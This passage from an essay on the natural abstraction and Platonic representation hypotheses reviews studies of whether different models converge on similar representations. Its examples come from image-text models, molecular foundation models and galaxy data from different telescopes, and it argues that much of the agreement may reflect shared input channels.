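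In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of overall similarity give positive scores even to unrelated representations, and that the scores rise as the lists of numbers get longer. Researchers also tend to compare many layers of each network and report the best match, which raises the scores of networks with more layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between inputs many times and measured how high the scores went by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks' representations still matched significantly in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

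Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse measure, so the two results are compatible. Coarse agreement may be enough for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since an abstraction is supposed to leave out details. Both models recognise cars, and that matters more than whether they agree on the ten nearest matches among 15 million pictures.

It is much less clear that the agreement between image and text models comes from the world rather than from people. Someone who writes a caption has normally seen the picture, so the words carry information that already passed through a camera and a human eye. People also decide what to photograph and which features to mention. The images and text come from largely the same channel, so we should expect models trained on them to share concepts such as "car".

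### Molecules in two notations

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read molecules as strings of text, and others read the three-dimensional positions of atoms. These two kinds agreed with each other more than the best-matched vision and language models did in earlier work. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were also more alike.

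But the text strings and coordinates given to the models encoded mostly the same information about each molecule, so they were not independent measurements. A string specifies which atoms are bonded to which, and Edamadaka and colleagues note that the small molecules in their test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the bonds already captured most of the relevant information.

Their other results fit the channel-relative view better. Two models with very similar designs, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, produced quite different representations. In general, training data influenced the representations more than design did. On structures unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. So agreement isn't always a sign that models have found something real, since two broken instruments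 that always show zero also give the same partition.

### Galaxies seen through different telescopes

Telescopes come closer to a fair test because they can record different kinds of light from the same object. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used optical images from the Subaru telescope, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which give a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength. They tested eleven families of models without further training. Nearly all the image models had learned from ordinary pictures or text, not from galaxies.

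The researchers measured how well each model's representations predicted a galaxy's mass in stars, rate of star formation and redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance). When models were given observations from different telescopes, those that predicted these properties better also had more similar sets of neighbouring galaxies in their representations. As in the work of Gröger and colleagues, this held for neighbours but generally not for the representations' overall structure.

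The same model processed the optical and infrared images, so the model itself could have produced some of the similarity between them. The comparison between images and spectra is more convincing because a separate model, trained on spectra, processed the spectra. The relationship there was much shallower but still statistically significant (p = 0.009). Borrell and colleagues argue that an image and a spectrum have almost no surface features in common, so the agreement must come from the galaxies themselves.

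*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same researchers, tested for more than similar neighbours. It examined 36 models at every stage of processing and found significant agreement about neighbours at some stage in all 139 comparisons between telescopes. Most of this agreement remained after the researchers removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so it doesn't come just from bright galaxies looking bright in every telescope.

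They then tested whether a formula for predicting redshift from one telescope's images would work on the other's. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Across 31 models and 45,000 galaxies, formulas tested on images from the same telescope had an average R² of 0.503. The same formulas all had negative scores on the other telescope's images, with a median of −1.43.

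Duraphe and colleagues conclude that models can organise galaxies similarly without encoding their physical properties in the same way. This is right, but it doesn't show that the telescopes lead to different macrostates. Common information requires a variable that someone can compute from either channel, but the two computations can be completely different. For example, people can measure temperature with a mercury thermometer or a pressure gauge, but each needs its own scale. Both telescopes' images allowed moderately good predictions of redshift, provided that each set had its own formula, so redshift is at least partly available through both channels.

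The same study also looked for a shared description directly, by fitting one transformation to the images and another to the spectra so that their outputs agreed as closely as possible. This made it easier to match a galaxy's image with its spectrum, but the matching was still poor, scoring 0.038 on a scale where 1 means the right galaxy always ranks first.

The telescopes are different channels in a way that pictures and captions are not, though humans designed all of them, and the researchers converted the images to the three-colour format that ordinary vision models expect. A bigger limitation is that, for their tests of physical properties, Borrell and colleagues used only galaxies that appeared clearly in both the optical and the infrared images. The infrared telescope can detect stars that dust hides completely from the optical surveys, but requiring a clear image from both telescopes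 leaves out galaxies that only one of them can detect, which is where different channels should disagree most. If dust hides a galaxy completely, an optical telescope gives the same reading whether the galaxy is there or not, so both possibilities belong to one macrostate for that telescope but to different macrostates for the infrared one.
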